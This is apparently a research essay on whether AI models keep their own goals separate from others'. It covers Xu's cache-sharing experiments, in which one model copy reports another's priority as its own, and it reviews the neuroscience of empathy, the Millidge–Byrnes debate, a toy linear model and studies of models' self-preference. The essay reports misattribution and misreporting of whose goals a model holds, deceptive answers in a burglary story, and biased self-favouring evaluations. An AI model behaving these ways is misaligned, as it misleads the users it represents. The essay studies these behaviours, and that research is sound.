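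Each copy first writes a sentence explaining its choice. Xu then lets Theta read Lambda's cache while Theta writes a short reflection and answers multiple-choice questions. If o_own is what an attention head would read from Theta's memory alone, and o_par what it would read from Lambda's, the head now outputs

o = o_own + β(o_par − o_own),

where β is the share of the head's attention that goes to Lambda's memory.

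In all 600 episodes, Theta gave the right surcharge, which it could only have gotten from Lambda. But when Xu asked Theta which priority it had received at the start, Theta named Lambda's priority in 49.3% of answers with Qwen and 49.1% with Llama. Without access to Lambda's cache, Theta never made this mistake.

A rate of about half is what we would expect if ownership made no difference at all. Suppose a model prefers priority A to priority B with probability q, whoever holds them. If Theta holds A and Lambda holds B, Theta will claim Lambda's priority with probability 1 − q. If they swap, it will do so with probability q. Xu used both arrangements equally often, so the average is

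½(1 − q) + ½q = ½,

whatever the value of q. The detailed results fit this explanation. In Qwen, for instance, "lowest cost" lost to the competing priority in 78% to 90% of answers, no matter which copy held it.

When Xu doubled the weight of Lambda's memory, the error rose to 95.8% in Qwen and 85.1% in Llama. In one episode, Theta had chosen a plan because it was reliable. After gaining access to Lambda's memory, Theta wrote that it had chosen a different plan because it was fast, and gave Lambda's code word as its own.

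The word "you" in Lambda's card seems to explain little of the error. The error was almost as common when Xu rewrote the card in the third person (47.8%) as it was with the ordinary card in the same set of Qwen episodes (52.3%). The ordinary card says "You were assigned", so a question about "your" priority could match Lambda's card as well as Theta's. Such a match would fit the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues described, in which a model finds information by matching a label in the question to a copy in the text.

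The confusion extends beyond self and other. When the two cards gave different priorities for Robin, Theta repeated the version on Lambda's card about half the time. So Theta seems to lose track of which card any piece of information came from, and its mistakes about itself are one result.

### Moving the memory

A cache records the position of each token but not whose text it was. In the experiments so far, Lambda's card occupied the same positions as Theta's, so the model couldn't use position to tell them apart. Xu therefore moved Lambda's memory to the positions just before Theta's card, without changing the memory's content. Existing systems use both arrangements.

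| Theta's answers | Qwen, same positions | Qwen, in front | Llama, same positions | Llama, in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Lambda's priority as the one it received | 49.3% | 5.0% | 49.1% | 43.4% |
| Names Lambda's priority as the one it is using now | 48.4% | 6.5% | 49.5% | 5.8% |
| Correctly names Lambda's priority as Lambda's | 17.3% | 12.8% | 41.0% | 31.5% |
| Gets its own and Lambda's priority both right | 4.7% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 11.1% |

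The move nearly eliminated the error in Qwen. In Llama, it changed Theta's answers about which priority it was using but had little effect on its answers about which one it had received. Xu doesn't know why the two models differ.

Even Qwen's improvement doesn't mean it had learned whose priority was whose, because both models became worse at naming Lambda's priority. They more often named Robin's instead, which was also the most common guess when Theta had no access to Lambda's cache. The move seems to have reduced the influence of Lambda's priority on every answer without strengthening its association with Lambda.

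When the cards also disagreed about the surcharge, the move reduced the share of Qwen's answers that gave Lambda's priority as Theta's own from 53.8% to 7.5%, but the share that gave Lambda's surcharge fell only from 50.4% to 42.2%. So position matters more for Qwen's answers about its own assignment than for its answers about facts. In Llama, both shares fell by about seven points.

Sending text worked much better than sending the whole cache. When Theta received a short reflection by Lambda as a signed message, it never named Lambda's priority as the one it had received itself. It also identified Lambda's priority correctly in 95.2% of answers with Qwen and 86.6% with Llama. Without a signature, Qwen made the error in 14.6% of answers and Llama never did, although about two-fifths of each model's answers named Lambda's priority as the one Theta was now using. Something besides the signature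 therefore also helps. The message differs from the cache in that it arrives after Theta's card, is text and contains much less, and Xu's experiments don't separate the effects of these differences.

The models couldn't reliably report the problem either. With Lambda's memory at double weight, 96.1% of Qwen's answers stated that somebody else's memory had been inserted, but so did 93.9% when the inserted memory was a copy of Qwen's own. Xu warns that an assistant negotiating for one person could read the other side's cache, adopt that side's priorities and report them as its own user's. But the experiment measured only the answers of two small models in one family of tasks, not whether they would act on the wrong priority in a real negotiation.

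### Honesty, confusion and concern

The burglary story couldn't have revealed this kind of confusion, because the model and Bob have the same goal of getting the espresso machine. The model would have given the same answer even if the training had caused it to mix up Bob's goal with its own. Xu could detect the mix-up only because the two cards contained different priorities.

The fall in deceptive answers is compatible with both possibilities, but giving Bob a different goal would distinguish them. Suppose the model's goal is still to get the espresso machine, but Bob collects plastic forks and asks which room he should try. If training taught the model to help Bob find what he wants, the model would send him to the bedroom. If training taught it to treat Bob's goal as the same as its own, the model might send him to the room with the espresso machine.

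Xu's results also suggest that similar representations don't necessarily cause confusion. Steele and colleagues found that models store Anna's belief and the truth in the same format but still report the right one, because they use the question to select between them. This selection failed when Theta read Lambda's cache. A model could therefore represent its own goals and other people's in much the same way without confusing them, as long as it kept track of whose they were.

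Neither experiment measured concern for anyone's welfare, so the results can't settle whether *Against empathy-by-default* is right that overlap would not produce such concern by itself. Theta had no opportunity to help or harm Lambda. In the burglary story, the "honest" answer helps Bob, the thief, steal an espresso machine, so a model that cared about the owner might well send him to the wrong room.

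Concern would be easier to recognise if the model had to give something up to help someone who hadn't asked. For example, Bob might be about to walk into a room with a rotten floor, and the model could warn him only by revealing where the espresso machine is. Learning to answer Bob's questions truthfully would not by itself lead the model to warn him, because he hasn't asked about the floor.

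## What does empathy in people require: shared states, a clear boundary, or both?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people care for others because they share their feelings. Part of the disagreement is about words, since "empathy" can mean several different responses to someone else's suffering. Suppose Noor burns her hand on the steam pipe of the coffee machine while her coworker is watching. He might respond in any of these ways:

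| Response | What it involves | Noor's coworker |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional contagion | Catching a feeling without recognising where it came from | He becomes tense and upset but doesn't connect this with Noor |
| Affective empathy | Sharing a feeling while knowing that it began with the other person | He feels something like her distress and knows that she is the one who is hurt |
| Cognitive empathy | Working out what another person thinks or feels | He realises that her hand hurts, whether or not this upsets him |
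| Compassion | Warm concern and a wish to help | He wants her to be all right and fetches cold water |
| Personal distress | Being upset in a way that centres on oneself | He can't bear to watch and goes outside |

Compassion can feel different from the other person's suffering. In an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the neuroscientist Tania Singer explains that empathy involves negative emotions, while compassion involves positive ones.

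Some researchers define empathy as requiring a boundary between self and other. De Vignemont and Singer count a shared feeling as empathy only if the person knows that somebody else is its source. *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing* describes Bird and Viding's model, in which contagion becomes empathy only when a person tags the feeling as someone else's. Others use the word broadly enough to include contagion. So whether empathy requires a boundary is partly a matter of definition, but the choice of definition doesn't affect what makes the coworker fetch water instead of going outside.

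### Feeling what someone else feels

*Empathy* (Preston and de Waal, 2002) proposed the perception-action model, an influential account of how people come to share feelings. In this model, when the coworker attends to Noor's pain, this automatically activates his own representations of being in pain, which prepare the bodily reactions that go with pain unless something inhibits them. The model would explain why people respond more strongly to those who are familiar or similar to them, and to troubles they have had themselves, since their own representations then fit the other person's situation better.

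Some of their evidence comes from animals. In one experiment, rhesus monkeys could pull either of two chains for food, but the chain that delivered more food also gave another monkey a shock. Two-thirds of the monkeys preferred the other chain, although it delivered only half as much. Of the rest, one stopped pulling either chain for five days and another for twelve. They may have cared about the other monkey or just found its reaction unpleasant. In a different experiment, a rat could have pressed a bar to end another rat's shocks, but it crouched in the farthest corner instead, which looks more like personal distress.

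In *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*, Singer and colleagues (2004) looked for shared representations in the human brain. They scanned women whose partners sat next to the scanner. Each woman sometimes received a painful shock and sometimes got a signal that her partner was receiving one.

Both events activated the anterior insula and the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex. Activity in these regions was related to the women's empathy scores. Regions that process where and how the body hurts, such as the sensorimotor cortex, responded only to the women's own shocks. Singer and colleagues concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not the bodily sensation.

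### Does the same region mean the same code?

A scanner of this kind measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains many neurons, so two experiences could activate the same voxel through different neurons. The anterior insula and the cingulate cortex are also active in many kinds of tasks, and were among the regions most often active across more than 3,500 imaging studies of all kinds. The overlap might therefore reflect attention or arousal.

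Another reason for doubt is that both regions still respond when people born unable to feel pain see others in pain, according to *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*. These people can't be reactivating a pain they have never felt, although their brains may have developed unusual ways of doing the task.

Recordings from individual neurons avoid the problem of voxel size. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* describes single neurons in the cingulate cortex that were active both when a person felt pain and when the person saw someone else in pain. So some of the overlap exists in individual cells. But neurons in this region also respond to attention and to the expectation of reward, so the few cells that respond to both felt and observed pain may not represent pain itself.

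*Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) compared patterns across the whole brain. The researchers applied heat of 46, 47 or 48°C to the arms and feet of 28 volunteers. In other trials, the volunteers looked at pictures of injured hands and feet and imagined the injuries happening to themselves. They rated the pain after each trial.

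Each pattern works like a linear probe, with a weight for the activity in each voxel. For the volunteers' own pain, the researchers used weights from earlier research. For observed pain, they fitted new weights and tested them on people left out of the fitting. They then counted how often each pattern responded more strongly to the highest level of pain than to the lowest:

| Pattern | Own pain | Observed pain |
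|---|---|---|
| For own pain | 100% | 32% |
| For observed pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither 32% nor 64% differed reliably from the 50% expected from guessing. The two sets of weights were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). The pattern for observed pain included regions that people use to think about others' thoughts and intentions, such as the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet towards the back of the brain.

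This is good evidence against the idea that seeing an injury reproduces the brain's full response to being hurt, but weaker evidence that nothing is shared. Krishnan and colleagues fitted each pattern to one kind of pain, and they acknowledge this isn't the most sensitive way to find a common component.

They also looked for patterns within the two disputed regions and again found no transfer between own and observed pain. But the patterns there hardly tracked observed pain, with accuracies of 71% in the insula and 57% in the cingulate cortex, so a pattern trained on the volunteers' own pain had little to detect.

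In *Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness* (2016), Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Tusche and colleagues gave 19 women painful shocks and disgusting tastes, and had them watch a friend receive the same. A classifier trained to detect the women's own pain from activity in the left anterior insula and the cingulate cortex could also detect when their friend was in pain. But it also detected disgust and unfair offers of money, so the shared pattern seems to represent unpleasantness, or perhaps only importance, rather than pain specifically.

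In the right anterior insula, the patterns mostly differed both between kinds of experience and between self and other. The shared patterns were also weak. Several had a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2, which means an unbiased classifier would be right roughly 54% of the time.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, report that pictures of injured limbs and pictures of pained faces evoke some of the same neural representations and some different ones. Results from photographs of hands may therefore not apply to a partner's face.

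### Do some people share more than others?

About a quarter of people report feeling pain themselves when they see someone else hurt. If only they have shared representations, averaging over everybody could hide the effect. Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, tested this with 40 such people and 25 others. An arrow showed whether the volunteer or the experimenter would receive a shock, and one to three lightning bolts showed how strong it would be. (The experimenter only pretended to receive shocks.)

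A classifier could tell trials about the volunteer from trials about the experimenter in both groups, but less accurately in people who feel others' pain. This fits the idea that their brains distinguish less between self and other. The more direct evidence for a shared code is harder to interpret. A classifier trained on the volunteers' own pain detected the experimenter's pain better than chance in some regions, and one trained on the experimenter's pain detected the volunteers' own in every region. But a classifier trained on the experimenter's pain couldn't detect the experimenter's pain in new trials. The lightning bolts were also the same for both people, so part of what transferred may have been a response to the symbols.

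To test whether empathy for pain depends on the same mechanism as one's own pain, researchers have to change one and see whether the other changes too, because brain scans can't show this. In earlier experiments from Claus Lamm's laboratory in Vienna, people who felt less pain after taking a fake painkiller also showed less empathy for pain. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids, eliminated both effects. Expectations could explain such results, because someone who expects a painkiller to work may also judge other people's pain differently.

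To reduce that problem, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave 35 volunteers naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another, and told them that the pills improved the brain scan. The researchers predicted that naltrexone would increase both pain and empathy. Instead, volunteers on naltrexone rated their own shocks as less painful and found it less unpleasant to see another person receive them. Their estimates of how much the other person suffered didn't change reliably.

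Naltrexone reduced both kinds of unpleasantness. A shared mechanism would predict that the two change together, but they were expected to increase, and naltrexone did not affect how long the volunteers could keep a hand in cold water. A drug that dulled unpleasant feelings in general would produce the same result. Braunstein and colleagues also note that other laboratories have not yet replicated the earlier placebo experiments.

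So people probably share a general sense that something bad is happening, but much less of the pain itself. That sense could still be enough to motivate help. The coworker can want Noor's pain to stop without feeling a burn on his own hand.

### Why the boundary matters

Sharing a feeling helps a person understand someone else only when both are in a similar state. *How Much of Me Do I See in Other Minds?* gives the example of a hiker who is thrilled to cross a rope bridge while the person next to her is terrified. To respond well, she has to set her own excitement aside. Otherwise, she will underestimate the other person's fear, an error called emotional egocentricity bias.

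Someone else's emotion can also distort a person's judgement of her own. Hartmann, Lengersdorff and colleagues (2022), in *Emotional Ego- and Altercentric Biases in High-Functioning Autism Spectrum Disorder*, measured bias in both directions with a virtual ball-tossing game that gave two people opposite emotions at the same time. Being close to someone doesn't protect against egocentric bias and may even make it worse, as the title of *Mothers are more egocentric towards their own child's bodily feelings* indicates.

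The right temporoparietal junction seems to help people distinguish themselves from others. *The Transdiagnostic Relevance of Self-Other Distinction to Psychiatry* reports that this region is active when one's own beliefs differ from another person's, and that stimulating it affects how well people can avoid imitating others. However, controlling imitation is very different from comforting someone, and the region also combines information from different senses.

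A clear boundary between self and other seems to go with more empathy. Mattan and colleagues asked volunteers to report what each of two computer figures could see, one labelled as themselves and the other as somebody else. Volunteers did worse when the two views differed, but those with higher empathy scores were less affected. De Guzman and colleagues trained people to keep their own movements separate from someone else's. Afterwards, the trainees' motor pathways responded more strongly to other people's pain. The training should have weakened this response if sharing and separation were simply opposites. However, a response in the motor pathways isn't the same as concern, and the training involved movements rather than feelings.

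The boundary may also affect whose suffering a person tries to relieve. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* says that resonating with someone's pain can lead either to concern for that person or to a sense of threat to oneself that gets in the way of helping. *A Neural Model of Empathic States in Attachment-Based Psychotherapy* likewise associates personal distress with withdrawal instead of care.

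Batson and colleagues tested the difference between distress and concern in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). Volunteers watched a woman who appeared to be receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some knew that they could soon stop watching if they refused, while others would have to watch to the end. Volunteers who mainly felt distressed tended to help only if they would otherwise have to keep watching, while those who mainly felt concern tended to help in either case.

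If Noor's coworker feels only his own discomfort, going outside relieves it as well as fetching her water would, and is easier. He fetches the water if he wants Noor's pain to stop. Knowing that the distress is hers makes it possible for him to want this, but doesn't guarantee that he will. Batson's experiments distinguish distress from concern, but they don't show that people become distressed because they confuse someone else's feelings with their own.

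Children's development fits this account. Babies often cry when they hear another baby cry. Preston and de Waal report that children begin to help after the first year, even when they are upset themselves, and that as they grow older they become less distressed and their help becomes more appropriate. Many other abilities develop over the same years, so the growing boundary between self and other may be only one cause of these changes.

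While the experimenter seemed to be receiving shocks, people who feel others' pain reported focusing more on the experimenter than the remaining volunteers did. On a scale from 0 (thinking about oneself) to 10 (thinking about the other person), they averaged about 6, and the remaining volunteers averaged 4.3. This complicates the idea that a weak boundary turns attention inwards, which would predict that they thought mostly about themselves. Sharing pain vividly can evidently go with paying more attention to the sufferer, at least when people rate their own attention afterwards.

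### Understanding without concern

Accurate cognitive empathy doesn't guarantee compassion. A swindler needs to know what his victim hopes for and fears, but he can use this knowledge without wishing the victim well. Psychologists often illustrate the point with psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. On the traditional view, people with psychopathy understand what others feel but don't share those feelings.

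*Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues, 2013) reports brain scans of offenders with psychopathy as they watched films of hands caressing, hurting or rejecting one another. Regions involved in the offenders' own experience of such contact responded less than they did in other men. The difference became much smaller when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt. The offenders may therefore be able to share others' feelings but seldom do so without a reason.

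The traditional view that psychopaths understand other people's perspectives normally is also in dispute. In *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (2018), Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers found that prisoners who scored high on psychopathy were less affected in their judgements by what another figure could see. These prisoners could still work out the other viewpoint when the task required it, so they may understand others accurately when asked to, but less automatically than most people do. Neither study measured whether the men would help anyone, and results from male prisoners may not apply to callous people outside prison.

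A lack of shared pain doesn't make someone callous, either. Three-quarters of people don't report feeling pain when they see others hurt, and few of them are psychopaths. Ordinary people can also override any pain they do share. Krishnan and colleagues point out that many volunteers in obedience experiments were willing to inflict substantial pain on an innocent person because an authority figure told them to.

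## Would a sharper separation weaken empathy that a model had learned?

A learner that represents other people's distress as it represents its own might come to care about them, in which case a sharper separation could weaken its concern. This argument depends on three premises:

1. Reuse: a learner represents and predicts others with its model of itself.
2. Carry-over: the values it attaches to its own states therefore also attach, at least in part, to similar states in others.
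3. Survival: further training doesn't remove the carry-over.

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Millidge, 2023) gives the fullest defence. An animal's brain receives only simple reward signals, such as pain and the taste of food, but it has to judge a vast number of situations, including some it has only imagined. So it learns a reward model, which predicts reward from the brain's representation of a situation. If the brain has similar representations of being burned and of seeing another animal burned, a reward model trained only on the animal's own burns will predict something bad in both cases. The animal then has a reason to prevent the other's burn, although all its rewards are selfish.

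Like the perception-action model, Millidge's account predicts that concern is greatest for those most like oneself. But evolution could also have favoured concern for relatives and allies directly, so this pattern is not enough to show that his explanation is right.

### Would a learner reuse its model of itself?

Millidge argues that reuse is efficient. A learner with no overlap between self and other would need two versions of every concept, such as "pain in me" and "pain in someone else", and at least twice the storage and data. The value slot that serves for both Anna's belief and reality fits this argument. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), a master's project at the University of Bath, also reports that small neural networks developed shared representations resembling mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. These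 representations depended on a coupling between self and other as well as on network size, so the result isn't evidence that any large enough network will develop them.

In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that a mind need not reuse its own machinery to predict others. He argued that people predict others by putting their own brains into a similar state because they have no other way to model something so complicated. An AI could build a separate model of a person, perhaps with different algorithms, and keep it isolated from the AI's own goals. He imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would predict people's reactions, and even smile at them when that was useful, while regarding them as machines with levers.

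Yudkowsky was thinking of software that can swap one program for another. A language model processes everything with the same weights, so the economy argument applies better to it than to his paperclip maximiser.

The order in which language models learn raises a different problem for reuse. Millidge's animal feels its own pain first and then extends its reaction to others. A language model first learns about distress from text about other people, and learns to answer as an assistant only in post-training. If the assistant has anything like distress, the model probably represents it with what it learned about people, as the emotion vectors derived from stories suggest. But concern can carry over from self to other only if the model is already averse to its own distress. Pre-training doesn't directly create that aversion, because it only trains the model to predict the next token.

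Carauleanu and colleagues train the overlap into the model rather than relying on reuse to arise by itself. They expect this to help partly because of evidence from people, though that evidence is only correlational. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more overlap between self and other in the anterior insula, and people with psychopathic traits show less when they respond to pain.

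### Would the carry-over last?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts and what AI developers could learn from it, disputes the survival premise in *Against empathy-by-default*. He points out that tofu and feta look alike, but an adult's feelings about one don't carry over to the other. Eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are at least as different, since only eating it fills you up.

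Byrnes's argument about learning is more important than the analogy. In a comment under Millidge's essay, Byrnes describes a learner whose only reward is eating chocolate. At first, it may also predict a reward when it sees somebody else eat chocolate. But no reward arrives, and each error corrects its reward model a little, until it predicts a reward only when it eats chocolate itself. Byrnes accepts that thoughts of one's own happiness and of a friend's will still share some neurons, but he denies that this overlap will keep motivating anyone.

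Millidge replied that people do lose some empathy with experience. When they keep it, he suggested, another part of the brain may detect whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then supply a real reward or punishment. He also agreed with another commenter that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect. The two therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, since both think concern lasts only if something keeps rewarding it. Millidge thinks that mechanism builds on the carry-over.

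In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains what such a mechanism has to do, using the example of a large spider. If the brain punished you only for seeing the spider, closing your eyes would end the punishment, and you would eventually learn not to mind a spider you couldn't see. To stay afraid of it, you need your brain's reward system to punish you for hidden spiders too. The generalisation from visible to hidden spiders has to happen in that system, because experience would correct it if it happened anywhere else. Byrnes thinks innate circuits generalise in the same way to a friend who is suffering out of sight.

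Developers of language models face a similar choice. In post-training, they often train a separate model on human preferences and use its scores as rewards for the assistant. If that model also gives low scores to harming strangers in situations its examples didn't cover, the assistant is penalised there, so its aversion to such harm can last. If only the assistant's own expectations generalise, later rewards can correct them and weaken the aversion.

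Byrnes also assumes that learning never stops. This is true of brains, but most deployed language models have fixed weights between rounds of training, so any carry-over that lasted until the end of training would remain. Training also corrects only the mistakes that its examples expose. If a model never had to choose between its task and helping a stranger with a burned hand, training would not directly correct how it makes that choice, although the model might apply a distinction it had learned elsewhere.

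Even in people, mistakes that do little harm may persist. In the discussion of *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes considers why people tense their stomachs when they see somebody else punched. Tensing for no reason does almost no harm, but failing to tense before a real punch does a lot, so he suggests that the brain hardly corrects false alarms. This could preserve a wince, but it is less likely to preserve a willingness to make sacrifices for others, because those mistakes harm the person who makes them.

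A commenter suggested that empathy could survive for a different reason. When people depend on one another, as small children depend on their parents, another person's wellbeing predicts their own, so rewards keep reinforcing concern for that person. Byrnes replied that such kindness would end when the situation changed. An assistant whose rewards depend on satisfied users might likewise be attentive to users but indifferent to anyone whose complaints never affected its training.

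### A toy case

A small calculation shows how separation and concern can come apart. Suppose a learner represents distress with three numbers. The first records what all distress has in common, the second marks it as the learner's own, and the third marks it as somebody else's:

own distress = (2, 1, 0)

other's distress = (2, 0, 1)

The shared part has length 2, each owner tag has length 1, and all three directions are at right angles to each other. A linear probe can subtract the third number from the second, which gives +1 for the learner's own distress and −1 for somebody else's, so without noise it identifies the owner every time.

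Yet the two states are very similar. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is

(2·2 + 1·0 + 0·1) / (√5 · √5) = 4/5.

Let the learner's aversion to a state x be w·x, where w is a list of three weights. If the weights start at zero and the learner trains only on its own distress, every correction is a multiple of (2, 1, 0), so w is too. With w = (2, 1, 0)/5, the learner's aversion is 1 for its own distress and 4/5 for Noor's, although nobody trained it to care about her.

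Suppose later training moves the aversion onto the learner's own tag, so that w = (0, 1, 0). The learner's aversion to its own distress is still 1, but its aversion to Noor's is now 0. The representations haven't changed, so their cosine is still 4/5 and the probe is still perfect. Perfect decodability is therefore compatible with any amount of overlap short of complete identity, and with strong concern or none.

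Starting from the first set of weights, ordinary training with a target of 1 for the learner's own distress and 0 for Noor's would reach (2/9, 5/9, −4/9) rather than (0, 1, 0). This solution gives the same responses, 1 and 0, but keeps some weight on the shared part and cancels it with a negative weight on the other's tag.

To see what a sharper separation would change, we can vary the length of the owner tags and repeat the calculation. The gap between the two responses approaches its target at a rate proportional to the square of the tag's length, so doubling the length makes this part of the correction four times as fast.

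The final result depends on the training method too. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation. With the simplest version, training minimises

(1 − w·own)² + (w·other)² + |w|².

The table gives the aversion to the other's distress as a percentage of the aversion to one's own:

| Length of owner tag | Probe accuracy without noise | After training on own distress only | After further training on both, no penalty | After further training on both, with penalty |
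|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.8% | 0% | 98% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 0% | 29% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 7% |

The penalty preserves some of the carry-over because a learner with short tags needs large weights to distinguish the two states. Byrnes mentioned regularisation as a possible reason why empathy lasts, but said he didn't know how it would work. This is one way it could. But the penalty also weakens the learner's aversion to its own distress, to 0.45 with the shortest tag and 0.70 with the middle one.

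A sharper separation therefore reduces the initial carry-over and speeds up its removal. Under a penalty, it also reduces the carry-over that remains. Real activations are noisy, so a probe might miss a very short tag. A probe's failure could then be a sign of overlap, even though its success is little evidence against it. In Claude, the vectors for the present speaker's fear and the other speaker's fear are nearly at right angles, so an aversion learned along one would barely respond to the other.

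### Does a model evaluate things differently when they are its own?

In the toy case, concern disappears once evaluation depends on the owner tag. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) provide evidence that a model's information about who it is can affect its evaluations. They ran 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the basic task, a model receives the names of two AI systems and a list of words such as "love", "peace", "hate" and "war", and must write one of the names after each word.

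On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each sorted between 87% and 98% of the words in their own favour. But the preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through the developer API. The website adds hidden instructions that identify the model, and the researchers suspected that GPT-4o couldn't identify itself without them. When they asked it through the API which version of Claude it was, it answered that it was Claude 2.0.

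This allowed them to assign an identity with a single line of instructions. The figures are the share of words that GPT-4o sorted in GPT's favour:

| What GPT-4o was told | GPT against Gemini | GPT against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its identity | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| That it was ChatGPT | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| That it was the competitor | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash reacted less strongly to a false identity. When told it was GPT, it showed no clear preference between GPT and Gemini. Models from four other families also preferred whichever system they were told they were, or at least preferred their true identity less when told a false one. The effect even appeared with Kingo, an invented system that the models can't have learned anything good or bad about.

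Mentioning a name was not enough to produce the preference, since "You are not ChatGPT" often made a model favour the other system. To test whether the models were only role-playing, Lehr and colleagues also told them to be neutral and unbiased, and Gemini's preference didn't change. This is weaker evidence against role-play than the researchers suggest, because a model can keep answering as ChatGPT while following the added instruction badly. If the assistant is itself a character, it is also unclear what a preference without role-play would be.

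The results show that self-identification can change how a model evaluates names, so an owner tag can affect a model's judgements as well as help a probe. They don't show that the models care about themselves or care less about anyone else. The task makes the model choose between two names, so a slight preference could decide nearly every word, and a model that gives one system the good words has to give its rival the bad ones. The models may also associate "I" with good words because training text and post-training present the assistant as helpful. Lehr and colleagues report similar preferences when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies. Those evaluations matter more in practice, but they are still judgements of merit. To study concern, researchers could tell a model that it is Kingo and ask how much of its task it would give up to prevent a loss to Kingo, to another system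 or to a person.

### Would separation erode the concern?

The argument that empathy would erode assumes an agent that is rewarded only for its own goals. When this agent treats someone else's distress as its own, it puts in effort that brings no reward, so training favours any change that prevents this. Better representations give training more distinctions to use. Millidge suggests that larger models may have wider empathy, but that their reward models may also draw finer distinctions. The evidence that probes read a character's belief more accurately in larger and post-trained models is compatible with a trend towards finer distinctions, though it concerns beliefs and not distress.

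The argument is sound for an agent with purely selfish rewards, but developers don't train assistants that way. If training also penalised harm to others, the target for Noor's distress would no longer be zero. In the toy case, setting the target to 1 for both states makes the learner equally averse to both, however long the tags are. Telling people apart weakens concern for others only if something rewards the learner for treating them differently.

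Researchers could test whether separation erodes concern by using agents that earn rewards only for their own goals, can see when others are in distress, and lose reward by helping. Others' wellbeing must not affect the agents' later rewards, or the agents might help out of self-interest. If the agents' representations of their own and others' distress became more distinct during training, but they still helped as often and gave up as much reward to do so, separation would not be what erodes concern.

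### Can there be real empathy without a boundary?

Others argue that empathy requires separating self from other. Without that separation, Noor's coworker would have no more reason to fetch her water than to go outside, and he may also misjudge what she needs. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes how a sympathetic but inattentive person may want others to have what he would like himself.

The problem is even clearer with goals than with feelings. A commenter on Millidge's essay pointed out that if one agent's liking for chocolate leaks into another without a marker for whose liking it is, the second agent will want to eat chocolate itself, rather than want the first agent to have some. If there is only one bar, this puts the two agents in conflict.

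Engineers who deliberately build in the carry-over have met the same difficulty. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), an agent judges another's situation with its own value functions, which estimate how much future reward a situation will lead to. The researchers note that using the functions for the agent's own task would assume that everyone has a similar task, so they use functions learned from randomly generated rewards. They reward the agent when its actions improve the other's situation on average across these functions. This avoids projecting a single goal onto others, but the agent can't tell from an average over random goals what a particular person wants.

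*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes agents that know only their own rewards and must estimate everyone else's. An agent can use its model of its own reward to estimate another's if all the agents want the same things. When they want different things, this method estimates what the agent itself would receive in the other's place, which may be very different from what the other receives.

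This is a good argument that accurate help requires a boundary between self and other when people want different things. It is weaker when they want the same thing, since two agents that both want a fire put out can help each other without tracking which of them wants it. A boundary also doesn't guarantee help, because, as Byrnes points out, sympathy itself gives people a reason to look away from suffering.

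If a model reliably marked which beliefs and wishes belong to whom, researchers could test directly whether its empathy depends on that marker. They could remove the marker, for instance by editing the self-index, and then have the model help people whose wishes differ from its assigned goal and from each other's. If the model still gave each person what that person wanted, and gave up some of its own reward to do so, empathy would not require a boundary between self and other. The researchers would have to check that the edit left no copy of the ownership information elsewhere in the model.

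### Is separation beside the point?

The remaining view is that concern depends on what a system learns to value, rather than on how much its representations of self and others overlap. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) built agents with separate parts for prediction and concern. The agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

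Each agent has a model of itself and a separate model of its partner with the same structure. It scores an action by

(1 − λ) · own expected payoff + λ · partner's expected payoff,

where λ is the weight it gives to the partner. Take a single round, and suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p. Cooperating then costs the agent 1 + p points and gives the partner 4 − p more. The agent cooperates if

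λ(4 − p) > (1 − λ)(1 + p), which simplifies to λ > (1 + p)/5.

The threshold lies between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on what the agent expects. If λ is zero, the agent defects no matter how well it predicts its partner.

Simulations of the repeated game gave similar results. Learning about the partner helped cooperation a little near the threshold, but it didn't produce cooperation at λ = 0. Agents kept cooperating when both cared strongly about each other, but an agent that cared much more than its partner could be exploited. Albarracin and colleagues also consider a negative weight on the partner's payoff, which represents spite. The agent then uses the same predictions to make its partner worse off.

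Byrnes makes a similar point about people. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he proposes that a brief, involuntary simulation of someone else's feeling can trigger a different feeling, such as pleasure at a rival's suffering. If so, using the same representation for one's own pain and another person's would not determine whether one responds with pity or glee.

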